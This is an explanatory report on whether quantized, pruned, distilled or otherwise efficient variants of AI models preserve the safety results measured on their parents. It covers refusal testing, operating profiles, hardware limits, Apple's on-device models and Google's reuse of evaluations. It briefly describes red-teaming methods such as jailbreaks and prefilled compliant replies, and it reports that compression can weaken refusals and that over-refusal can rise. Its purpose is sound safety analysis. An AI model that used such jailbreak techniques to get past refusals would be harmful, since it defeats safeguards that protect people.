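# Do Efficient, Task-Specific AI Models Keep the Safety Properties Tested in General-Purpose Models?

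## What is compared: a general-purpose model, its efficient variants and their safety tests

A general-purpose AI model can do many jobs, such as answering questions, writing code and describing images. Developers usually run safety tests on the model before releasing it. The full model is often too large or too slow for phones, cars, robots and services that must answer in a fraction of a second, so companies also make smaller, faster or narrower versions for these uses. The results of the safety tests may not still hold for those versions.

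The simplest case is a chat model that a company trains and tests in a data centre, where each weight (a number learned in training) takes up 16 bits. Someone then rounds every weight to one of sixteen values, without retraining the model or changing its instructions. Each weight now needs only 4 bits, so the model fits on a phone. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes this as the usual situation on phones and laptops. A third party often makes the copy with a single command, checks at most that it is still capable, and assumes that its refusals haven't changed.

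One example is Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the E4B model, one of the two smallest, needs 9.0 gigabytes of memory for text at 16 bits and 2.3 gigabytes in a compressed mobile format that mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights. The report also describes safety tests in which models of every size rarely broke Google's content policies, but it gives no separate safety results for the compressed copies. *Gemma 4 QAT models*, Google's June 2026 announcement of those copies, promised to preserve the model's capabilities and quality and did not mention safety tests. Google may well have run some, but an outsider can't look up whether it did.

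### Models, variants and builds

As quoted in a European Commission consultation paper (2025), the European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can go into many different products. A comparison of safety also requires the developer to have published safety evaluations of the model, since without them there are no tested properties that an efficient variant could keep.

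The parent model is the one that was evaluated, and a variant is a smaller, faster, compressed or specialised model related to it. Developers make variants by quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits), pruning (removing weights), distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) or fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). In the phone case, the parent is the 16-bit model and the variant is its 4-bit copy. A variant can also be a separately trained model. Google DeepMind trained E4B separately from the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, but a company that replaces the larger model with E4B could reasonably treat the larger model as the parent if it relies on that model's test results.

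A build is the exact combination of weights, number format, runtime software and hardware used to run a model. One variant can have many builds. For example, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Google made a version of the smallest Gemma 4 model specifically for the Tensor chip in its Pixel phones.

Builds need their own word because two builds with the same specifications can behave differently. Kaya made two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, both at 5.00 bits per weight. Kaya wrote the opening words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let each copy continue. The copy for MLX, software for Apple's chips, produced harmful content 4.1 percentage points more often than the original model. The copy for llama.cpp, another program for running models locally, showed no significant change.

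### The operating profile

An operating profile describes the tasks, users, inputs, time limits and hardware a system is designed for. A hospital's note-taking assistant and a homework helper could use the same build but have very different operating profiles.

The idea comes from software reliability engineering, especially the work of John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Nobody can test every possible input to a program, so Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, proposed testing by likely use. The tester lists the inputs the program will receive, estimates how often each will occur, and draws test cases in those proportions. Musa and Ackerman called this list and its frequencies the operational profile. If the tests match actual use, the failure rate in the laboratory estimates the failure rate in the field. In one example, Dennis Christenson of AT&T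 used 13 weeks of trial data to predict failures in telephone-switching software over two years, and overestimated the failure rate by at most 13 percent.

*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) later defined the operational profile more broadly, as a quantitative characterization of how people will use a system. *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) traces the concept to a 1987 book by Musa and two colleagues. By 1996, people were also finding uses for it outside reliability work.

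It fits AI safety tests quite well, because a refusal rate is an average over a particular mix of prompts, and a different mix gives a different rate even if the model stays the same.

### Four things that safety tests measure

"Safety" covers several properties here, and testers measure them in different ways.

Some safety tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes capability evaluations among the practices it highlights for managing risk, according to the summary in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. To find the most a model can do, testers give it hard tasks from the relevant field, often with tools and repeated attempts, and record how many it completes. They then compare the result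 with a capability threshold, the level at which the developer's own safety framework requires extra safeguards. Because a low score is reassuring, these tests tend to favour small variants. On LiveCodeBench, an ordinary coding test, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scores 80.0% and the smaller E4B variant scores 52.0%.

Refusal is a different kind of property because the developer trains it into the model. A model that refuses to give information may still have that information in its weights. Testers measure the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Some disguise the requests with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around the training), and some write the start of a compliant reply themselves, as Kaya did. Testers also have to send harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Kaya used 250 harmless requests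 from the XSTest test set.

Google DeepMind's published tests of Gemma 4 are mostly of this kind. The model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists five categories of content that the models should not produce: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The testers left out the safety filters that a finished product might have, so the results describe the model alone.

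A safety test's score can depend heavily on who or what judges the replies. When Kaya wrote the opening words of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, a second language model labeled 21.1% of the replies harmful. Kaya read a sample and estimated 38.3%. Much of the gap came from replies that hit the length limit just as the model began to comply.

Fairness and truthfulness make up a third group. To test truthfulness, testers can ask questions with known answers and count the errors. To test fairness, they can set multiple-choice questions in which one option relies on a stereotype, or ask an open question and check the answer for stereotypes. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) used both fairness methods on compressed models. One open prompt came from a landlord whose late-paying tenants included some students and some middle-aged people. The prompt didn't call for a generalisation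 about either group, and a judge model scored whether the answer contained one.

The last property is physical safety in control tasks such as driving or moving a robot arm. A list of prompts is not much use here, because each action changes what the model sees next. Testers need a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a track, where the model drives and they count collisions, near misses or failures to stop. Time matters as well as accuracy. Musa and Ackerman already counted a correct answer as a failure if it arrived later than the requirements allowed on the specified hardware. A car at 50 km/h covers about 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds, so a model that correctly recognises a pedestrian 0.2 seconds late loses that much braking distance. A faster variant could therefore be safer even if it is slightly less accurate.

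### What it means to preserve a safety property

Let s be a safety score on which higher is safer. For refusal, s can be the refusal rate. For driving it can be the share of test runs without a collision, and for dangerous capability the share of dangerous tasks that the model fails. Write s_D(p) for the score of parent p on profile D, and s_D(v) for the score of variant v on the same profile. The variant preserves the property within a margin m if

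s_D(v) ≥ s_D(p) − m

The tester has to fix the margin, m, before seeing the results, because the choice of m can decide whether a model passes. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports refusal rates for a specialised profile, harmful medical requests. Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of these requests at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy lost 6.6 points, so it fails with a margin of 5 points and passes with a margin of 10. Meditron-7B, a model for medical use, went from 10.2% to 7.3%. It passes with the 5-point margin, although it lost more than a quarter of its refusals.

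Meditron-7B's copy also passes the preservation test, even though it fails to refuse more than nine in ten harmful requests. The test only compares a variant with its parent, so a faithful copy of an unsafe model will pass and still be unsafe.

The definition concerns rates, so the two models may still differ on individual prompts. Kaya found that an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B got a different label from the original on 9.6% of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rate of harmful replies stayed almost the same.

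A test that finds no significant change in safety does not prove that safety was preserved. Kaya treats two builds as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the change in harmful replies was between −3.0 and +3.0 points based on the judge model's labels, which meets this standard. Kaya's own labels covered fewer replies and gave a range of −9.1 to +10.7 points. They also show no significant change, but a 10-point rise in harmful replies is within that range, so these labels alone cannot establish that safety was preserved.

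### When the model and the profile both change

The definition holds the profile fixed. Real products often don't. A company takes a model that its developer tested on general prompts, compresses it, and then puts it to work on a new profile D'. The difference between the published score and the score in the product then has two parts:

s_D'(v) − s_D(p) = [s_D'(v) − s_D'(p)] + [s_D'(p) − s_D(p)]

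The first bracket is the design effect, which compares the variant with its parent on the new profile. The second is the profile effect, which compares the parent's results on the new profile with its results on the old one.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a pharmacy puts a 4-bit copy of a chat model into its phone app. The developer reports that the original model refuses 98% of harmful requests on a general test. The pharmacy writes its own test based on the kinds of questions its customers send, where a harmful request can look much like an ordinary question about doses. On this test, the original model refuses 92% of harmful requests and the 4-bit copy refuses 85%.

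| Refusal rate (invented) | Parent | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| General test | 98% | 97% |
| Pharmacy's prompts | 92% | 85% |

The customers' model refuses 13 points less often than the published figure. The design accounts for 7 of those points (92 to 85) and the profile for the other 6 (98 to 92). Less aggressive compression might recover the 7 points, but the other 6 would still be lost even if the pharmacy ran the full parent model on a server.

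The table also shows how a reasonable check can mislead. Suppose the pharmacy compares the two models only on the general test. It finds a loss of 1 point, well within a 5-point margin, and concludes that compression did no harm, but the loss on the prompts that matter is 7 points. Real models can show a similar gap. When Kaya wrote the start of the model's replies to harmful requests, the standard 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 6.2 points more often than the original. On a separate set of jailbreak prompts, where the model began its own replies, the same copy showed no significant change. The design effect therefore has to be measured on the profile in question, which means running the parent on it too. That is awkward for a company that has only ever had the small build.

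People who make, use and regulate these models disagree about how much of this measuring is necessary. Some hold that the parent's evaluation covers the variant. In *Model Card for gemma-4-E2B-it (QAT, GGUF)*, leok7v similarly writes that the base model's biases and limitations carry over to a home-made phone build. Others, including Ferrara, hold that an evaluation is valid only for the exact artefact tested, so every build needs its own. Still others hold that safety comes from the narrow task and the surrounding system, including its filters, its limits on what the model can do and its human supervisors, so testers should evaluate the whole product.

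## How latency, power and memory limits shape a model

Companies usually compress a model because the original doesn't fit in a phone's memory, answers too slowly or drains the battery. All three problems depend largely on how many bytes the chip has to store and fetch, so most of the methods below reduce that number.

### Why memory sets the speed

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It uses each weight for every token (a word or part of a word), so its arithmetic units stay busy. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch practically all the weights from memory again, and it uses each of them once.

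*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calculates the imbalance for an ordinary computer processor, which can do about a trillion operations a second but fetch only about 50 gigabytes a second. The processor therefore needs 20 operations per byte to stay busy. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs one multiplication and one addition, which makes only 4 operations per byte, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

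Memory bandwidth therefore puts a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

To generate each token, a phone has to read all of a model's weights from memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, so a phone that reads 60 GB a second can generate at most about 3.8 tokens a second. At 4.5 bits, the weights take up 4.5 GB and the limit rises to about 13 tokens a second. This cuts the minimum time for a 200-token answer from 53 seconds to 15. A chip with faster arithmetic would not change either time. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) do the same calculation for a flagship phone that reads 77 GB a second and get 19 tokens a second for 8 billion weights at 4 bits. They get 838 for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip.

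Real speeds are lower, sometimes much lower. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving a single user. Nvidia's L4 chip reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, but the much faster H100 reached only 27%, because the processor that sends it work couldn't keep up. When a chip is held back this way, halving the bytes it reads from memory won't double the speed.

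A data centre can also fetch a weight once and use it for many customers' requests, while a phone or robot usually has only one request to process. Services that promise very fast replies to each user face a similar limit, which is one reason to offer a smaller model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark.

The weights also have to fit. According to *Lever* (2026), smartphones have roughly 10 GB of working memory, which the operating system and other apps share, while flash storage holds far more but delivers only about 5 GB/s. *LazyWeights* (2026) accounts for this by adding a storage term to the time for each token:

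t ≈ max(S/β, t_arith) + S_st/β_st

S is the number of bytes of weights, β is the memory bandwidth and t_arith is the time for the arithmetic. S_st is the part of the weights that doesn't fit in memory and has to be read from storage, at bandwidth β_st. Suppose a phone has 5 GB of memory free for the 8-billion-weight model. The 16-bit version leaves 11 GB in flash, which adds 2.2 seconds to every token, so the phone produces about 0.4 tokens a second. The 4.5-bit version fits in memory and can reach 13 tokens a second, so making the file 3.6 times smaller makes the model run more than 30 times faster.

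The chip also reads the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. Patel and Singh calculate that Meta's Llama 3 8B needs 0.54 GB of cache for about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB for 128,000. Reading the cache along with the 4.5 GB of weights lowers the example phone's maximum speed from 13 tokens a second to 12 in the shorter conversation and to under 3 in the longer one, assuming the phone has room for the cache.

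The speed a model needs depends on how it is used. Thirteen tokens a second is fast enough for a person reading a chat, but a car or robot must act within a fixed time. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes networks with far less time, which decide in under a microsecond which events to keep at particle colliders. Engineers build those networks directly into the hardware.

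### Energy, heat and battery

Fetching a number takes much more energy than calculating with it. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) quotes Mark Horowitz's measurements for an older generation of chips. An arithmetic operation took 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip took 1,300 to 2,600.

Among newer estimates, *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) uses 7 picojoules per bit for working memory, and *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) assumes about 20 for the type found in phones. With these figures, reading the 8-billion-weight model once takes 0.9 to 2.6 joules at 16 bits and 0.25 to 0.7 joules at 4.5 bits. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* gives 0.1 picojoules for an 8-bit multiplication and addition, so the arithmetic for one token would take about a thousandth of a joule, not counting the energy used to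 move numbers around inside the chip.

By these estimates, running the memory at its full 60 GB/s draws between 3.4 and 9.6 watts. Patel and Singh put the entire power budget of a phone, which has no fan, at one to ten watts. Compressing the model doesn't lower the memory's power draw at that speed, but it shortens the time the phone has to sustain it, so each answer uses less energy.

Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, ran a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on phones twenty times in a row with one-second breaks. An iPhone 16 Pro started at about 40 tokens a second and had dropped to 23.7 by the last four runs, as it slowed itself down to limit heat. The twenty answers, of 819 tokens each, used 5% of its battery. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra used about 0.15 joules per token, although this is a rough reading from the phone's own battery gauge with the screen off.

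A phone can generate more text before it reaches its temperature limit if it runs the model more slowly. In a stress test in *EnerInfer* (2026), a phone running the same size of model started with its case at 37 °C. At its default settings, it reached the limit after 40 seconds and 690 tokens. At a slower, more economical setting, it lasted 165 seconds and produced 1,784 tokens. A designer who needs a guaranteed speed has to plan for a warm phone, and may have to pick a smaller model than they would based on a short test alone.

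### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each weight w with a small whole number q:

q = clip(round(w/s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

Here b is the number of bits. The scale, s, is the gap between neighbouring values that the format can represent, and the zero point, z, is the whole number that stands for a weight of zero. Clipping moves anything outside the allowed range to the nearest end of it. When the model runs, the software turns q back into an approximate weight:

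restored weight = s(q − z)

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Four bits allow 16 values with 15 gaps between them, so the scale s is 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05, and the zero point z is 6. For a weight of 0.12, w/s is 2.4, which rounds to 2, so q = 2 + 6 = 8. The restored weight is 0.05 × (8 − 6) = 0.10. Rounding changes each weight in this group by at most half a gap, or 0.025.

If the largest weight were 1.95 instead of 0.45, the gap would grow to 0.15 and z would become 2. A weight of 0.05, which the first scale keeps exactly, would then be rounded to zero. One large weight can reduce the precision of every weight that shares its scale, so software splits the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale.

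Those scales take up space. A group of 64 weights at 4 bits each needs 256 bits. A 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset (usually −s × z, stored in place of z) bring the total to 288 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, the same overhead gives 5 bits per weight. Smaller groups fit the weights more closely but make the file larger.

Quantization reduces memory, bandwidth and energy use. It keeps the model's layers and connections but slightly changes nearly every weight.

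Post-training quantization only rounds the finished weights, as in the phone copies described earlier. Quantization-aware training needs the developer's resources, because the developer trains the model further while simulating the rounding. The model makes its predictions with the restored weights, and training adjusts the underlying full-precision weights to compensate. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, which would give training no signal for how to adjust the weight. The software therefore ignores the rounding when it calculates the adjustments, a technique called the straight-through estimator.

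Lavie and colleagues write that quantization-aware training can greatly reduce the loss of accuracy. A model rounded after training differs from its parent only by rounding errors, but a quantization-aware model has had extra training, so its behaviour also depends partly on the data used in that training. For example, if the developer left out the examples that taught the parent to refuse, the variant could drift away from that behaviour.

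### Formats and calibration data

Download lists often show GGUF, MXFP4, AWQ and GPTQ side by side, although they aren't alternatives to one another. GGUF is the file type that llama.cpp uses, and it can hold weights in many number formats. Q4_K_M, a popular choice for GGUF files, stores most weights at about 4 bits and some at 6.

MXFP4 is a number format with unevenly spaced 4-bit values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus their negatives. Each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are procedures for choosing each weight's value. In Kaya's builds, both produce the same 4-bit format as plain rounding, with groups of 64 weights.

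The table uses Kaya's figures for bits per weight and applies them to the example of 8 billion weights and 60 GB/s.

| Format | Bits per weight | Size | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16 | 16 GB | 3.8 |
| 8-bit, groups of 64 | 8.5 | 8.5 GB | 7.1 |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.0 | 5.0 GB | 12.0 |
| Q4_K_M in a GGUF file | 5.0 | 5.0 GB | 12.0 |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 (plain, AWQ or GPTQ) | 4.5 | 4.5 GB | 13.3 |
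| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 4.25 GB | 14.1 |

Plain rounding looks only at the weights. AWQ and GPTQ also use calibration data, a sample of text that someone runs through the original model beforehand. They try to keep each layer's output close to the original on that text, which means making this quantity small:

‖WX − ŴX‖²

W stands for the layer's original weights, Ŵ for the restored ones and X for the inputs that reach the layer when the model processes the calibration text. If rounding changes two weights by 0.02 each, the one that usually multiplies an input of 10 produces an output error of 0.2, while the one that usually multiplies an input of 0.5 produces an error of 0.01, so it is more important to round the first weight accurately.

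AWQ finds the channels (columns of weights that share an input) whose inputs are large. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the inputs down to match, so the rounding error matters less. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the ones it hasn't reached yet to offset the errors so far. Patel and Singh report that GPTQ can compress a model with 175 billion weights in a few hours of GPU time.

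An input that rarely occurs in the calibration text has little influence on the sum. If the text consists of encyclopedia articles, nothing in either procedure specifically protects weights that matter mainly when a user asks for something harmful. A later section covers experiments on whether refusals suffer in practice. Two people can apply the same method to the same model with different calibration text and end up with different builds, and the difference won't show in the file size or the name of the method.

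Kaya's measurements show how much builds can vary within one format, even when they all use 4.5 bits per weight. Kaya took the original models' replies to 200 harmless prompts and measured how much less probable each build made them. For Qwen2.5-3B, log-likelihood per token fell by 0.144 with plain rounding and by 0.080 with AWQ. The GPTQ build failed completely, with a drop of 9.3, but GPTQ worked on Llama-3.2-3B, where the drop was 0.043.

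Some chips work fastest when activations, the numbers flowing through the network, also have few bits, but this is harder to do. Patel and Singh note that in models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few channels carry activations about a hundred times larger than usual, and simple 8-bit rounding then degrades the model sharply. To avoid this, LLM.int8() processes those channels at higher precision, while SmoothQuant scales their activations down and the corresponding weights up.

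### Pruning and distillation

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero if they seem to contribute little. It can remove many weights without much damage, but the model often speeds up less than expected because the remaining weights are scattered through memory, and ordinary chips handle irregular access badly. The file also has to record where the remaining weights are. If half the weights of a 4-bit model are zero, storing the rest takes an average of 2 bits per original weight, and a map with one bit per position raises that to 3.

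Structured pruning removes whole units such as channels, attention heads or layers. This leaves a smaller standard network that runs faster on any chip and needs less memory and energy. However, it is coarser than removing individual weights, and a unit that is useless on most inputs may still do something important on a few. A common compromise is 2:4 sparsity, which removes two weights out of every four, a regular pattern that some chips can use to run faster. Whoever prunes a model must decide what counts as a small contribution, and if that decision depends on sample text, the choice of text matters, as it does for AWQ and GPTQ.

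Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. For each position in a text, the teacher gives a score u_i to every possible next token. A temperature τ turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(u_i/τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(u_j/τ)

With scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens, τ = 1 gives probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%, while τ = 2 gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The higher temperature makes the teacher's second and third choices easier for the student to learn from. A typical loss, which training tries to make small, is

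L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, p_S) + λτ² · KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

The cross-entropy, CE, is computed at ordinary temperature and penalises the student for giving a low probability to y, the token that comes next in the text. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ p_T log(p_T/p_S). It is zero when the student's softened probabilities p_S match the teacher's p_T, and it grows as they differ more. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and τ² keeps the second term from shrinking at high temperatures.

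Distillation can ease every constraint discussed so far, because the designer can make the student as small as the device requires. It also changes the model the most, because the student need not keep any of the teacher's weights. The loss compares the two models only on the training texts, so a student that closely matches its teacher on homework questions may never have been trained on the teacher's responses to requests for a weapon.

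### Experts, caches and shorter reasoning

A mixture-of-experts model has many weights but uses only some of them for each token. In certain layers it contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts. A small router scores them, picks the best few and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ g_i E_i(x)

where x is the input, E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i is the router's weight for it. The sum covers only the chosen experts. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion per token. At 4.5 bits it would read about 7.3 GB per token, allowing 8 tokens a second at 60 GB/s, whereas reading all the weights would allow only 2. The design saves bandwidth, energy and arithmetic. It doesn't save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, and all 26 GB must be within reach. Quantizing such a model can also nudge the router's scores,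 so that a different expert handles the token.

Other changes shrink the key-value cache. Attention, the part of the network that uses information from earlier tokens, consists of many parallel heads, and in older designs each head has its own cache. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one. By Patel and Singh's figures, Llama 2 7B needs 2.1 GB of cache at about 4,000 tokens, while the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, which uses grouped-query attention, needs a quarter of that. Layers can share a cache too. This saves memory and, in long conversations, bandwidth, but the developer normally has to train the model that way.

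A company can also prune the cache of a finished model by discarding entries that seem unimportant. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) tested this on Apple computers. With long inputs, one 4-billion-weight Qwen model ran up to 1.75 times faster. With 512-token inputs, pruning increased peak memory by as much as 155.5%. Pruning doesn't change the weights, but the model loses access to some of what it read, possibly including part of its instructions.

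Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and each token takes time and energy. At 13.3 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning delay the answer by 75 seconds, and 200 tokens by 15. A developer can limit the reasoning, turn it off or train the model to reason more briefly. Only training changes the model's weights, but all three options reduce the reasoning it does before answering, which may include considering whether to refuse.

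Speculative decoding saves time without this drawback. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. In the standard version, the rule for rejecting guesses ensures that the final text follows the main model's probabilities. Approximate versions accept more guesses but change the output. The draft model also takes up some extra memory.

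### Apple's on-device models

Apple combines most of these methods. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model with about 3 billion weights for phones and other devices. At 16 bits the weights would take up 6 GB. Apple used quantization-aware training to bring them down to 2 bits, or about 0.75 GB, which raises the ceiling at 60 GB/s from 10 tokens a second to 80. (The true size is somewhat larger, partly because Apple stored the table that represents the vocabulary at 4 bits.)

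With 2 bits, each weight has four possible values. Apple used −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times a scale factor, and found that training ran more smoothly than with −2, −1, 0 and 1. Training also adjusted the scale factor. The last 37.5% of the layers reuse the cache from earlier layers, which makes the cache 37.5% smaller. Apple stored the cache at 8 bits.

Apple distilled the model before compressing it. It trained the small model on about 14 trillion tokens, expanded it into a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts and trained that further. It then retrained the small model on the last tenth of its data, using the expanded model as the teacher. After compression, Apple added low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights trained to make up for lost quality while the compressed weights stayed fixed.

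Apple published scores from before and after these optimizations. Even with extra training and adapters, compressing the on-device model to 2 bits lowered its score from 67.8 to 64.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 85.1 to 82.3 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Apple's larger server model, compressed after training to about 3.6 bits, lost 0.8 points on MMLU and gained 1.1 on IFEval.

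Apple's June 2026 announcement of the third generation describes two on-device models, both compressed with quantization-aware training. AFM 3 Core again has 3 billion weights. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, keeps them in flash storage and uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Apple distilled the whole family from Google's Gemini models but did not specify which ones. The new models therefore have two possible parents, a Gemini model that Google evaluated and Apple's own version before compression.

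An ordinary mixture-of-experts model would be too slow if it ran from flash storage, because the router may call for different experts at every token. In Core Advanced, a small network reads the prompt, picks a set of experts and loads them into working memory next to a large shared part that is always active. The network picks again only occasionally. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, observed the model from outside on a Mac and found that this happens about every 32 tokens. Simon also found that the experts are stored in a 4.95 GB file, or about 2 bits for each of the 20 billion weights.

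The interval matters because each load takes time. As a rough estimate, four billion weights at 2 bits each take up 1 GB, which takes 0.2 seconds to load from flash at 5 GB/s. A phone that loaded them for every token could not exceed 5 tokens a second. Loading them once every 32 tokens adds about 6 milliseconds per token, and the real delay should be lower because the shared part stays in memory. On Simon's Mac, Core Advanced and its separate safety models used 2.0 GiB of memory shortly after a long request, compared with about 15 GiB for an open model of the same class.

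The design makes safety testing harder. Apple sets the number of active weights separately for each use (speech, for example, uses 1 billion). Which part of the network processes a harmful request may therefore depend on the feature and the rest of the prompt, and a test with one number of active weights doesn't cover the others.

Apple's 2025 report lists 6 categories and 58 subcategories of sensitive content. Apple says it tested the models for safety before release, using human graders and automatic scoring, and also tested each feature that uses them. Separate guardrail models screen the main model's inputs and outputs. In the 2026 version, Simon found two guardrail models with 300 million weights each, running in their own process, so Apple could update them without changing the main model.

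Apple has not reported how compression affected any of this. Its 2025 before-and-after scores cover only MMLU and IFEval, and it does not specify whether the safety graders saw the 16-bit or the 2-bit model. The feature tests may well have used the compressed model, since the features run on it. The 2026 announcement mentions safety training in several languages, guardrail models and human red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), and describes "significant progress", but it includes no safety scores for either on-device model.

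## The view that a variant is covered by its parent's evaluation

Testing a model for severe risks takes a lot of expert time. Biologists try to get it to help make a weapon, security researchers see how far it can break into a simulated network, and volunteers talk to it so the developer can measure whether it changes their beliefs. Companies now release small models every few months. People who think the parent's evaluation covers the variant see little reason to repeat these tests on a model less capable than one that has already passed.

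### The argument from capability

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind sets them by working out the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and then defining each level as the minimum set of capabilities the model would need. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model can cause severe harm in some domain, such as biological weapons, only if its capability there reaches the threshold.
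2. The variant is no more capable than the parent in that domain.
3. The parent is below the threshold.
4. Therefore the variant is below it too.

If C is capability in the domain (higher is more dangerous) and T is the threshold, then C(v) ≤ C(p) < T for a variant v and its parent p. The developer only has to show that C(v) is no higher than C(p), which takes much less work than measuring C(v) exactly. One thorough evaluation of the strongest model can then cover a whole family of models.

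The argument also doesn't depend on the variant refusing harmful requests. Google sets its levels for a model "absent mitigation measures", meaning before counting any safeguards. If the parent couldn't give serious help with a weapon even when it didn't refuse, a compressed copy that refuses less often can't either. Someone who holds this view can accept that compression weakens refusals, which a later section examines, and still argue that the severe risks haven't changed.

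The parent's score should reflect what the parent can do, not just what it will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that on a biology test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which lowered its score. GPT-5.2-Codex did so 0.1% of the time. OpenAI counts these refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that skipped this correction could place a parent below the threshold only because it refused, and a variant that refused less would then reveal the ability the test had missed.

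### How Google borrows results

Google openly used this argument for Gemini 3 Flash, a faster model that it built from Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) says that the company could rely on Pro's results because Flash was less capable than Pro and Pro had not reached any critical level. It concludes that Flash was "unlikely" to reach one, which is slightly weaker than the argument's conclusion that Flash would not.

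Later cards applied the same reasoning, until Google tested a Flash model directly in August 2026.

| Model | Built from | Severe-risk results come from | Automated content tests compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
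| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Its own tests | Gemini 3.6 Flash |

The severe-risk results can come from a model other than the variant's parent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) names Gemini 3 Pro as the model's basis but relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode, because that was Google's most capable model at the time. This is consistent with the argument, which requires the comparison model to be stronger than the variant but not to be its parent.

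By July 2026, Google had stopped describing its new Flash-Lite model as less capable in every area. *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) acknowledges that the model excels at coding and at working as an agent. It scored 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of agentic coding tasks, up from 38.3% for the previous Flash-Lite. Google instead argued that the model had no meaningful new capabilities or material gains over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the domains that its safety framework covers. Google based this on its own assessments but included no scores from them in the card, so an outsider can't tell how close the two models are.

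Google did run separate tests of ordinary content safety. In automated text tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of policy violations was 8.14 percentage points lower than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's. The rate was 0.92 points lower in multilingual tests and unchanged with image inputs. Unjustified refusals rose by 5.32 points, which Google attributes to greater caution on sensitive topics. Specialists outside the development team also manually tried to make the model violate Google's content policies, and found it about as safe as its predecessor or safer.

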